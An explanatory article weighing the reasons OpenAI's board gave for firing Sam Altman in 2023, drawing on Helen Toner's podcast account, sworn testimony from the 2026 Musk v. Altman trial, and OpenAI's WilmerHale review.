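# Helen Toner's explanation of why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

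## What the board said in November 2023 and what it left out

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors explained the decision in only two sentences, which accused him of not having been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the staff then threatened to leave, the board relented, and Altman got his job back five days after the dismissal. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, was one of the four directors who had voted to remove him. In May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show, she gave specific examples of what the board had meant. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, rejected her account. The dispute came up again under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the company to trial over its move away from its nonprofit form.

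### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computing power for that work cost more than donations would cover, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a company that could take investors' money, an arrangement OpenAI (2019) called "capped-profit". The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions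 where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The directors therefore had to put OpenAI's mission before investors' profits. In written testimony in May 2023, six months before his dismissal, Altman told the US Senate that each director had a legal duty to further the mission and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, points out that the attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce that duty. In principle, a board that thought its chief executive was hindering the mission could dismiss him even if investors lost a lot of money as a result.

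OpenAI's board had eight members in 2019 and six by November 2023. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president, who chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, who had joined in 2021. These three outsiders needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever voted with them.

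The outside directors had careers elsewhere and did not run OpenAI day to day. Much of what such directors know about a company comes from the people they are supposed to supervise, especially the chief executive. If he tells them less than he should, he is in effect choosing what they can oversee. This board could therefore consider a complaint about candour sufficient grounds for dismissal, even if no money was missing and no law had been broken.

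### Two sentences

OpenAI (2023) published the November statement under the headline "OpenAI announces leadership transition". The body of the post has six sentences about Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive, and two about the reason for Altman's departure. In the first of those two, OpenAI wrote that a "deliberative review process" had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". In the second, it wrote that the board had lost confidence in his ability to lead.

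In the post, the directors alleged that Altman had not been fully candid with them (it does not mention investors, customers or staff), that this had happened over some period, and that it had made their work harder. They did not specify whether he had lied, left out something important, or given accurate but misleading answers. Many readers would have assumed that he had lied, although the board had not alleged it, because boards rarely dismiss a celebrated chief executive overnight for being reticent.

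Similarly, the phrase "deliberative review process" suggests an inquiry with some sort of record, but the board did not say in the post who carried it out, how long it took, what documents the directors reviewed, or whether Altman had a chance to reply.

The directors did not describe any specific act, give a date, or say whether Altman had been less than candid about safety, products, money or his other businesses. They used the word "hindering" but named no decision that they had got wrong, or had been unable to take, because of something he told them or failed to tell them. They also described the departures in soft language, writing that Altman "will depart" and that Brockman "will be stepping down as chairman" while keeping his job. According to O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, however, Brockman wrote that Sutskever had told him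 in a call that he had been removed from the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. OpenAI declined to answer questions about what the lack of candour had involved, and O'Brien called Altman's exit "mostly unexplained".

Reasons for a dismissal can come at three levels of detail: a conclusion, an example, and evidence. Much of the later argument about OpenAI depends on which level people were asking for. Suppose a charity dismisses its treasurer. "He was careless with money" is a conclusion. "In March he paid the same builder twice" is an example. The bank records of the two payments and the sworn testimony of the bookkeeper who saw them go out are evidence. Outsiders can only trust or distrust the conclusion. The example gives the treasurer something to answer and lets other people judge whether the offence was serious enough to justify dismissing him. With the evidence, they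 can check whether it happened.

The November statement gave only the board's conclusion. That conclusion had some value because four people with direct knowledge stood behind it, including an OpenAI co-founder. A reader who trusted those four might reasonably have accepted their word. But few readers outside the field knew who most of them were, and nearly everyone knew Altman.

### The five days

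Sutskever told Altman he was fired at noon on Friday 17 November, in a video meeting with the other directors except Brockman. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023) reported that Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, heard one minute before the public did. Other investors found out from social media and received no further information over the weekend.

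OpenAI's own executives did not have a clear explanation either. On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, one of the executives, wrote to staff that the decision had taken everyone by surprise and that he had held many conversations with the board to try to understand it, according to DP Tribune's *OpenAI exec addresses CEO Sam Altman's firing in note to employees* (2023). Employees also learned from an internal memo, obtained by Axios, that the cause was not "malfeasance". A group of executives and investors was negotiating for Altman's return, but by Sunday the talks had stalled over the makeup and role of the board, as Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported.

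Murati, the interim chief executive, moved to rehire Altman, and Metz (2023) reports that the board soon replaced her. On Sunday night the directors gave the post to Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft offered to take on Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

The same night, 19 November, the four directors sent the staff a memo defending their decision. They mainly repeated their earlier explanation in stronger terms, writing that removing Altman had been "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI", that he had "lost the trust of the board of directors", and that his "behavior and lack of transparency" had damaged the board's ability to supervise the company.

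The memo's wording differs from Friday's in two small ways. "Behavior" is broader than "communications" and could cover things Altman did as well as things he told the board. "Supervise" is plainer than "exercise its responsibilities", which makes the alleged harm a little easier to understand. After a weekend of questions, the directors had restated their conclusion but, as Deccan Herald noted, cited no specific incident.

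On Monday the employees published their letter, and Sutskever changed sides. On Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced a deal in principle to bring Altman back with a new board. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as a member. When OpenAI later announced Altman's return, it also promised an independent review of recent events.

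### What the critics asked for

The employee letter of 20 November had nearly 500 signatures when news of it first spread. By the end of the day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman returned.

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the staff's letter in full. Much of it attacks how the directors carried out the firing and their competence in general. In one sentence about the reasons for the firing, the staff told the directors that the company's leaders had made many requests for "specific facts", yet "you have never provided any written evidence". In the terms used above, the staff were complaining that they had neither examples nor the written evidence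 that would let someone check them.

The complaint is narrower than it first looks, because the letter also says the leadership team had "carefully listened to your concerns". The directors had therefore told the executives something, at least in conversation, though the letter does not say in how much detail. The letter was also partisan, written to force the board out. One of its signatories, Sutskever, had no need to ask for the board's reasons because he had voted on them three days earlier. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, but he did not say that the accusation against Altman was false.

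Shear, whom the directors had chosen to run the company, was also dissatisfied. PYMNTS quoted him as saying that the process leading to Altman's departure had "seriously damaged our trust", and he made investigating it one of his main objectives.

The Irish Times reported that venture capital firms with money in OpenAI were exploring legal ways to make the board reverse its decision, and that a person at one fund expected that a suit might come the next day. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to quit. He blamed the firing on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a motive they had never given. He was referring to Toner's ties to a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Nothing in the November statement supported his explanation, but the statement didn't rule out his theory or the others in circulation.

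The board had some defenders. Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, separated the decision from its handling and treated the outcome as a defeat of ethics by profit. This position was hard to argue in public that week because defenders had only the directors' word that the choice was right.

Altman gave his account of what the directors told him much later, when he testified as a defendant in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal". Quartz (2026) reported him saying that the board had offered him little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer kept returning to the phrase "consistently candid", and that Altman answered, "I do have doubts that was the full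 reason." Altman added that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning.

Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, because his honesty was under attack in front of a jury. Still, his testimony fits the documents from the time. If the directors told him only that he had lacked candour, they told him what they told the public. They may still have had examples to give, and Altman was not in a position to know everything they had discussed without him.

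### Toner's first interview

After stepping down from the board, Toner wrote on X that the decision to fire Altman had concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", and that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work. On 7 December 2023, the Wall Street Journal published an interview with her, which Robison (2023) summarised the same day in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.

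In it she said that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, and was meant to strengthen OpenAI and make it "more able to achieve its mission". Her statement narrowed the possible explanations. For three weeks outsiders had speculated that the directors were frightened by some technical advance or wanted to halt the company's commercial growth, and one of the four was now saying on the record that they were wrong.

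Toner also said that, as the staff revolted, a lawyer for OpenAI told her that the firing might bring down the company and that she would breach her fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of directors to act for those they serve, if she did not resign at once. She called this an "intimidation tactic". The lawyer's argument rests on the premise that a director's duty is to keep the company alive. Toner answered that her duty was to OpenAI's mission, and that even the company's destruction might be consistent with it. In their letter, employees had already cited a very similar remark as proof that the directors were unfit.

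OpenAI's own documents mostly support Toner's legal position. The 2019 agreements put the charter ahead of investors' money, and Altman had told the Senate much the same. Whether OpenAI's collapse would have benefited humanity is a separate question and far harder to establish. Robison's report gives only Toner's version of the conversation and does not name the lawyer.

When asked for the details behind the firing, Toner declined to discuss what Altman had done. The Journal's article did include one episode of the kind people had been demanding, about Altman's efforts to get her off the board. According to the passage quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, he approached other directors about removing her and left one of them with a misleading impression of what another thought. The newspaper attributed this to "people familiar with the situation", not to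 Toner.

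## The specific reasons Toner gave and what sworn testimony adds

On 28 May 2024, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner gave the details she had previously held back. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the directors, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases engaged in "outright lying to the board". She could not share every example, but she gave four from his dealings with the directors and described what two executives had told the board about working for him.

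In Musk v. Altman, Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. The main participants in the firing testified under oath, in depositions (recorded questioning before trial) in 2025 and before a jury in Oakland in April and May 2026. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims.

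Those claims were about the nonprofit's mission and Musk's money, and one of OpenAI's defences was that he had sued too late. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted that Musk's lawyers raised the firing to attack Altman's credibility. The verdict therefore didn't decide whether any of Toner's claims were true. The testimony is useful because, until then, most of what she said was supported only by her word and anonymously sourced press reports.

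### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner's simplest claim was that nobody told the board about ChatGPT before OpenAI released it in November 2022, and that the directors found out on Twitter. Altman has not disputed this. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a June 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reply. He said OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that its underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about a release plan.

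That is a decent answer. Some staff who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Toner's own deposition also helps Altman a little. She mentions that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4, a much stronger model, in the summer of 2022, so he was not hiding the technology from the directors.

In court, Toner repeated that she had learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, and that this was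 the first worry about Altman she raised internally.

Zilis is not a neutral witness, because Musk is the father of her children, his side called her, and his lawyers represented her. OpenAI's lawyer mocked her for recalling messages at trial that she had not recalled in her deposition. If her account is right, it partly answers the LessWrong post's main objection, that the episode would matter only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation set by the board, because he knew what the directors expected after they complained. Nothing in her testimony shows that he knew this before the launch, so the episode is better evidence that the board was poorly informed than that Altman was dishonest.

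### The Startup Fund

Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the Startup Fund, although he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. In deposition extracts published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), she explained how the directors found out. D'Angelo was at a dinner where other founders and investors asked him how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board to ask, and in the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned it.

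OpenAI said in February 2024 that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to start it and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Altman added a tax reason in court. He said he was general partner, the party that controls a fund, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and giving the role to anyone else would have had "adverse tax consequences". He also said he never received any money from the fund.

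Toner and Altman can both be right about the ownership, since a person can control a fund without earning anything from it. They disagree about whether he had a "financial stake", as she put it in her deposition. The LessWrong post reports finding no public statement in which he denied any financial interest in OpenAI. He had told the Senate he had no equity in the company, which was true. Toner may have been thinking of what he told the directors in private.

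Altman's tax explanation explains why the fund was in his name, but not why his fellow directors had to learn of it through a dinner conversation. They had reason to care even if he made nothing from it. Toner testified that OpenAI was contributing to the fund and giving its engineers' time to the companies it backed, in ways that might not benefit OpenAI's own investors. A director who controls such a fund should have told the board. It is less clear how much this omission contributed to his firing. Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, summarised Toner's testimony as saying that the fund was the primary reason, but Toner testified that there was no single cause.

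### Safety reviews

Toner's claim about safety was potentially the most serious one in the interview. She said Altman gave the board inaccurate information on "multiple occasions" about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She did not name a process, a product or a date.

McCauley's deposition supplies some of what was missing. A lawyer put six incidents to her, and she confirmed that each had contributed to the decision. Three of them concerned the safety board, a body that reviewed new models before release:

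- Altman had represented that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He had not disclosed that OpenAI had released a test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review.
- He had misrepresented the legal department's view, by saying it had told him that GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, did not need such a review.

These examples are specific, naming products and a place. But the lawyer described them, and McCauley mostly answered yes. Her answers are good evidence that the directors believed these things and acted on them, but weaker evidence that the directors had the facts right. The first two examples could also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's review procedures were new and loose (Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time), and Altman could have believed in good faith that the safety board had approved a feature,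 or that a small test did not need approval. The safety board's records would be better evidence on this than anyone's memory.

The GPT-4 Turbo incident is different because the person Altman allegedly lied to, Mira Murati, has testified about what appears to be the same conversation. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had exempted a new model from the safety board's review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Futurism's *Under Oath* reported.

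Murati, however, was an executive, not a director. If Altman lied to her, the board had a reason to distrust him, but that lie alone would not mean he had misinformed the board. It is also unclear what happened to the model afterwards. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a board cannot accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely says none was required. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume those facts.

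### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner and others published a paper for policymakers that seemed to criticise OpenAI and to treat its rival Anthropic more favourably. Altman was unhappy about the paper, which came out while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner said on the podcast that the paper's substance had nothing to do with the firing. She said the problem was that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out, while they were already discussing whether to dismiss him.

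Altman could have wanted to remove Toner for criticising the company in print without being dishonest. Sutskever testified that he too had supported her removal at least at one point. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he called her paper "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. The innocent reading is that Altman was sounding out colleagues, found some sympathy, and overstated or misremembered how much one of them agreed with him.

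The specific allegation is that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board. The objection in the June 2024 LessWrong post, that Toner was the only person making the accusation under her own name, was fair at the time, but McCauley has since supported the accusation under oath. She confirmed six incidents, including Altman's misrepresentation about her "allegedly saying Ms. Toner should obviously leave the board".

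This is the best supported of the false statements that Altman allegedly made to directors, because McCauley knows what she said. Sutskever would know what Altman said to him, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked about his discussion with Altman of Toner's removal, he did not remember the specifics.

Toner described a similar episode from six months earlier, in April 2023, when Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down because his conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran a product called Poe that used language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Toner said the directors had already agreed that a conflict became unacceptable when a director was closely involved with a company training its own rival models, which Quora was not doing. Brockman then gave a different reason for removing him. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first,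 and later found out that Altman had not tried to resolve the supposed problem. She thought Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director. That is her interpretation, and many boards would worry about the conflict of interest of a director whose company buys from both OpenAI and its competitors.

### The two executives and the 52-page memo

Toner said that in October 2023 two executives began telling the directors about their experiences with Altman. By her account, they described a toxic atmosphere, used the phrase "psychological abuse", said he was not the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI, and sent screenshots of him lying and being manipulative. She did not name the executives, but press reports identified them as Murati and Sutskever.

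Both had denied parts of this story in 2024, though neither said the complaints were untrue. Sutskever's lawyer said claims that he had approached the board were "categorically false". Murati's lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had gone to the board to get Altman fired or had supported the firing. Murati told staff that she had given feedback when individual directors asked for it, and that Altman already knew all of it.

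Toner's testimony contradicts Sutskever's lawyer. She said the process began when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After he talked with the outside directors, one of them (most likely D'Angelo, he thought) asked whether he had screenshots.

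Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he was worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear". He testified that he thought the appropriate action was termination.

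The memo gave the directors documents to look at, but Sutskever had checked very little of it. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had not asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, what Kwon had told Altman, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He also had not spoken to Diane Yoon, whom the memo described as present at meetings between Murati and Altman. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had believed Murati. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but he did not say he had learned that she was wrong. At least one complaint in the memo was first-hand. He said Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run.

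Murati's testimony matters more than the memo's length because it makes her a first-hand witness for part of what Sutskever had passed on. She said under oath that Altman had undermined her, pitted executives against each other and told people what they wanted to hear, and that the problems continued after he returned. Her testimony is compatible with a narrow reading of her 2024 denial, since she could have complained about Altman and supplied the screenshots without asking anyone to fire him. It is harder to reconcile with Toner's statement that both executives thought he was the wrong person to lead the company. Toner remains the source for the phrase "psychological abuse".

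Some of this could be ordinary friction at the top of a fast-growing company. According to the LessWrong post, a journalist could probably find five employees at almost any large American company who would anonymously call their chief executive manipulative. The post recommends ignoring general complaints in favour of specific ones with names attached. By that test, Murati's account of the legal exemption deserves considerable weight, while "toxic atmosphere" deserves very little. The complaints are about how Altman treated executives, whereas the November statement accused him only of a lack of candour with the board. However, the word "behavior" in the directors' memo to staff two days later may have referred to these complaints.

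Toner's claims about Altman's earlier jobs are the weakest in the interview. She said that managers at Loopt, his first start-up, had twice asked its board to fire him for deceptive and chaotic behaviour. The Wall Street Journal had reported this from anonymous sources. She also said that the start-up investor Y Combinator had fired him. Paul Graham, its co-founder, denied this, saying the firm had told Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and that Altman had agreed. Some readers of the LessWrong post replied that such an ultimatum amounts to a firing. Sutskever's memo contained a similar story, which Murati had heard from Lightcap and passed on to him. Sutskever had not checked it with Lightcap.

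### The argument from pattern

Toner said on the podcast that Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation for any individual case. After years of this, all four directors who fired him had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She made the same argument under oath, describing "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

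The argument depends partly on what a board is for. Part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know, so they have to decide whether they can rely on what he tells them next, even if they have never proved a single lie. A court, by contrast, has to decide whether a particular lie took place.

Critics can answer that several weak examples do not add up to a strong one, and the LessWrong post makes a version of this objection. Its author had some sympathy for the idea of a pattern but wanted "lots of solid evidence of medium-grade misconduct" and found much of the evidence ambiguous. The author's opinion of Altman was slightly better after the interview than before it.

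The objection is generally wrong. Suppose a kind of incident is twice as likely under a chief executive who habitually keeps his board in the dark as under one who is merely busy. One such incident should not change a director's mind much, but five unrelated ones are 32 times as likely under the secretive chief executive (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32). If each incident is equally likely under either, the factor is 1, and five incidents are no evidence either way. If all five come from the same witness or have the same innocent cause, they are little stronger evidence than one. Selection is also a problem, because directors who have worked with someone for years can probably find five awkward episodes if they look.

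The directors found out about ChatGPT from Twitter, about the fund through D'Angelo's dinner, and about the remark attributed to McCauley from McCauley herself. These sources are separate, so the three incidents reinforce one another. The complaints in Sutskever's memo came mostly from Murati, so they should count roughly as one witness's account, although other people have made similar accusations. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had worked under Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote publicly that Altman had lied to him on various occasions.

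Most of the incidents in Toner's account left the board with less information or less power. If Altman had simply been disorganised, some should have left it with too much of either. She testified that he also contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding an AI safety expert as a director, and that he put forward candidates with more of a commercial background. But Altman was sometimes open with the board, and directors explaining a dismissal will not list those occasions. For example, he told them that he wanted to make a campaign contribution of several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd, a former congressman whom he expected to rejoin the board. Toner thought the idea showed a "total disregard for the board's independence", but Altman dropped it when three directors objected.

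Altman's answer in court was mainly about his intentions. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, and he regretted the "misunderstandings", according to California Insider. Under cross-examination he said that he typically told the truth but had told the occasional lie, the Daily Journal reported. Asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so," according to DW. The November statement had not accused him of intending to deceive anyone, and the directors could have been right that they were not getting the full picture from him even if the jurors believed all of his testimony on this.

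The pattern argument is weakest where the directors did not test it. Toner acknowledged in her testimony that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give his side before the decision. She explained on the podcast that Altman would do everything in his power to undermine the board as soon as he suspected something. She may well have been right, but the directors still judged the latest incidents without hearing the explanations they expected to disbelieve. The memo suggested several other people they could ask, and Sutskever could not recall any discussion with the other directors about speaking to them. Talking to Kwon would have carried some risk of alerting Altman, but Kwon could have told them whether the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review.

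## How OpenAI and Bret Taylor answered

A couple of hours before finishing the episode, the makers of The TED AI Show sent Altman a transcript and invited him to respond. Taylor, who had joined the board only after the firing, replied instead, and the host read his full statement at the end. Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He said an independent board committee had worked with the law firm WilmerHale on an extensive review, and that WilmerHale had found the directors did not act out of concern about OpenAI's finances, product safety or security, how fast the company was developing its technology, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. He added that over 95% of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the former board's resignation, and that OpenAI was focused on moving forward.

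Taylor did not deny any of Toner's examples. He did not mention the launch of ChatGPT, whether the directors knew who owned the Startup Fund, or whether Altman had misreported McCauley's opinion of Toner. His silence is not an admission, since a chair with a few hours to respond has good reasons not to argue over details. But although Toner had finally given examples, he responded with a conclusion that lawyers had reached from documents the public could not see.

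Taylor's complaint that Toner kept returning to the subject has no bearing on whether she was right. It was also a little unfair because, according to the host, she had been advised to keep quiet during the investigation. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduces her post on X in which she called the episode her first long interview since the investigation closed.

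### The causes Taylor ruled out

Taylor mainly rebutted other people's theories, such as the rumour of a frightening technical advance, and most of his list does not contradict Toner. She had never claimed that the directors fired Altman over OpenAI's accounts or its promises to customers, and in December 2023 she had denied that they were trying to slow the company down. Her complaint was about what Altman told the directors. Taylor's list mentions statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not to the board. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner said in her deposition that the pattern concerned "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", neither of which is on the list.

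The item about product safety comes closest to contradicting Toner, who had said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Both claims can still be true, because the directors could object to false reports about those processes without believing that any product was dangerous.

The testimony makes this distinction harder to maintain. Local News Matters (2026) reported that Toner said Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. By the same account, he told the board that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review. McCauley, too, confirmed that three incidents involving the safety board had contributed to the decision. Directors with these complaints were surely thinking about safety to some extent. WilmerHale's finding is defensible if "product safety" means the dangers of a particular product, but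 misleading if the term also covers how Altman reported on those dangers. OpenAI did not explain which it meant.

"Finances" is similarly ambiguous. The company's accounts could have been in order even if a director failed to disclose that he controlled its venture fund. Along with the end of the review, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, new governance guidelines and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These measures would help with some of the problems Toner described, but companies often adopt them after a crisis, so they don't prove that she was right.

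### What WilmerHale found

A committee of two, Taylor and Summers, oversaw the review. They interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Over the next three months the firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, their advisers and OpenAI's executives. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

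Taylor's May statement to the podcast left out several findings favorable to the former board. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the November statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", that the directors had expected the firing to ease internal management problems, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. On a call with reporters, Taylor had gone further and said WilmerHale had concluded that the board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

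WilmerHale also criticised the directors for firing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting him address their concerns. It found that they had not expected the firing to destabilise the company, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The finding about the November statement gives Toner limited support. It means that the directors fired Altman because they thought he had not been candid with them, and were not hiding another motive, but they could still have been wrong about him. OpenAI attributed the firing to a "loss of trust" between the board and Altman, which some readers took as a polite way of saying that he had lied. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* points out that the phrase does not explain why the directors lost trust or establish whether they were justified.

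"Did not mandate removal" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. The LessWrong post takes "mandate" to mean a legal requirement, which seems right given the finding about discretion. On that reading, the law allowed the directors to fire Altman but did not require them to, as is probably true of most dismissals of chief executives. The main dispute is whether a sensible board would have fired him on these facts, and OpenAI published no opinion from WilmerHale on that. According to the post, this is normal because law firms usually report facts and legal judgements and leave other judgements to the client.

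Taylor announced that "we have unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. If he was speaking for the whole board, D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman four months earlier, now supported him. That is a good point in Altman's favour, since D'Angelo knew the original complaints first-hand. But D'Angelo had also seen what happened when the board removed Altman, and he could have thought Altman was the best available chief executive even if he hadn't changed his mind about the complaints.

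### The missing report

OpenAI's summary describes no incidents. In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley complained that the company had "relayed few specifics justifying this conclusion" and had not shown the investigation report to employees, the press or the public. The LessWrong post's author replied that companies rarely publish internal investigations and that this summary was about as detailed as such summaries usually are. The author also found the complaint ironic, because critics had attacked Toner's own board for giving too little detail.

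Toner and McCauley deserved that reply, but it does not help Taylor. If the four directors' bare conclusion in November was inadequate, so was the two-man committee's in March, especially as the committee had taken three months and was not trying to keep a company from collapsing over a weekend. The committee's conclusion had better support, because outside lawyers had interviewed people on both sides, but readers had to take the committee's word for what the lawyers had found.

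WilmerHale may never have written a report. Ronan Farrow, an investigative journalist, spent 18 months reporting on Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz. In an April 2026 interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, he said they had confirmed that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings. He contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. OODA Loop, however, reported in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted a report. OpenAI's summary mentions briefings and findings but no written report, which fits Farrow's account.

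If the findings were only oral, it matters who heard them. The LessWrong post assumed that at least five directors had read the report and still supported Altman, and counted this somewhat in his favour. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board later had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow that this was a lie, though Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. If Farrow's source is right, the later directors relied on what Taylor and Summers told them, and their support adds little to the committee's opinion.

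The committee's independence therefore matters. Neither Taylor nor Summers had taken part in the firing. But both had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and their committee later recommended that the board endorse his rehiring. Farrow described them as directors whom Altman had helped install. Taylor and Summers have said that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. Both accounts are probably true, since the two sides had to agree on the new directors.

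Zilis raised the secrecy again at the 2026 trial. Field and Lopatto reported her saying that what worried her "more than anything else" about the aftermath was that, in her view, the law firm OpenAI hired had not told the public what really happened. Her testimony adds little evidence, because she had left the board before the firing and wrote to Altman afterwards that she had "no idea what's going on". The committee released the summary, so it is at least as responsible as the law firm for what the public learned.

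### The exchange in The Economist and Altman's reply

In their article, Toner and McCauley mainly argued for regulating AI companies. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. Their experience there had convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

Taylor and Summers answered in the same magazine that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. This was closer to a denial than Taylor's statement to the podcast, but they did not say which claims were false. They added that both women had given ample input to the review. They went into detail on one example, the launch of ChatGPT. Like Altman, they said ChatGPT was a research project built on an existing model. That may explain why nobody thought to tell the board about the launch,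 but it does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody did.

Taylor and Summers also overstated WilmerHale's findings. According to the published summary, the directors' decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, which is a finding about their motives. Taylor and Summers presented it as rejecting the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. That is a judgement about whether he deserved to be fired, and the published summary makes no such judgement about safety.

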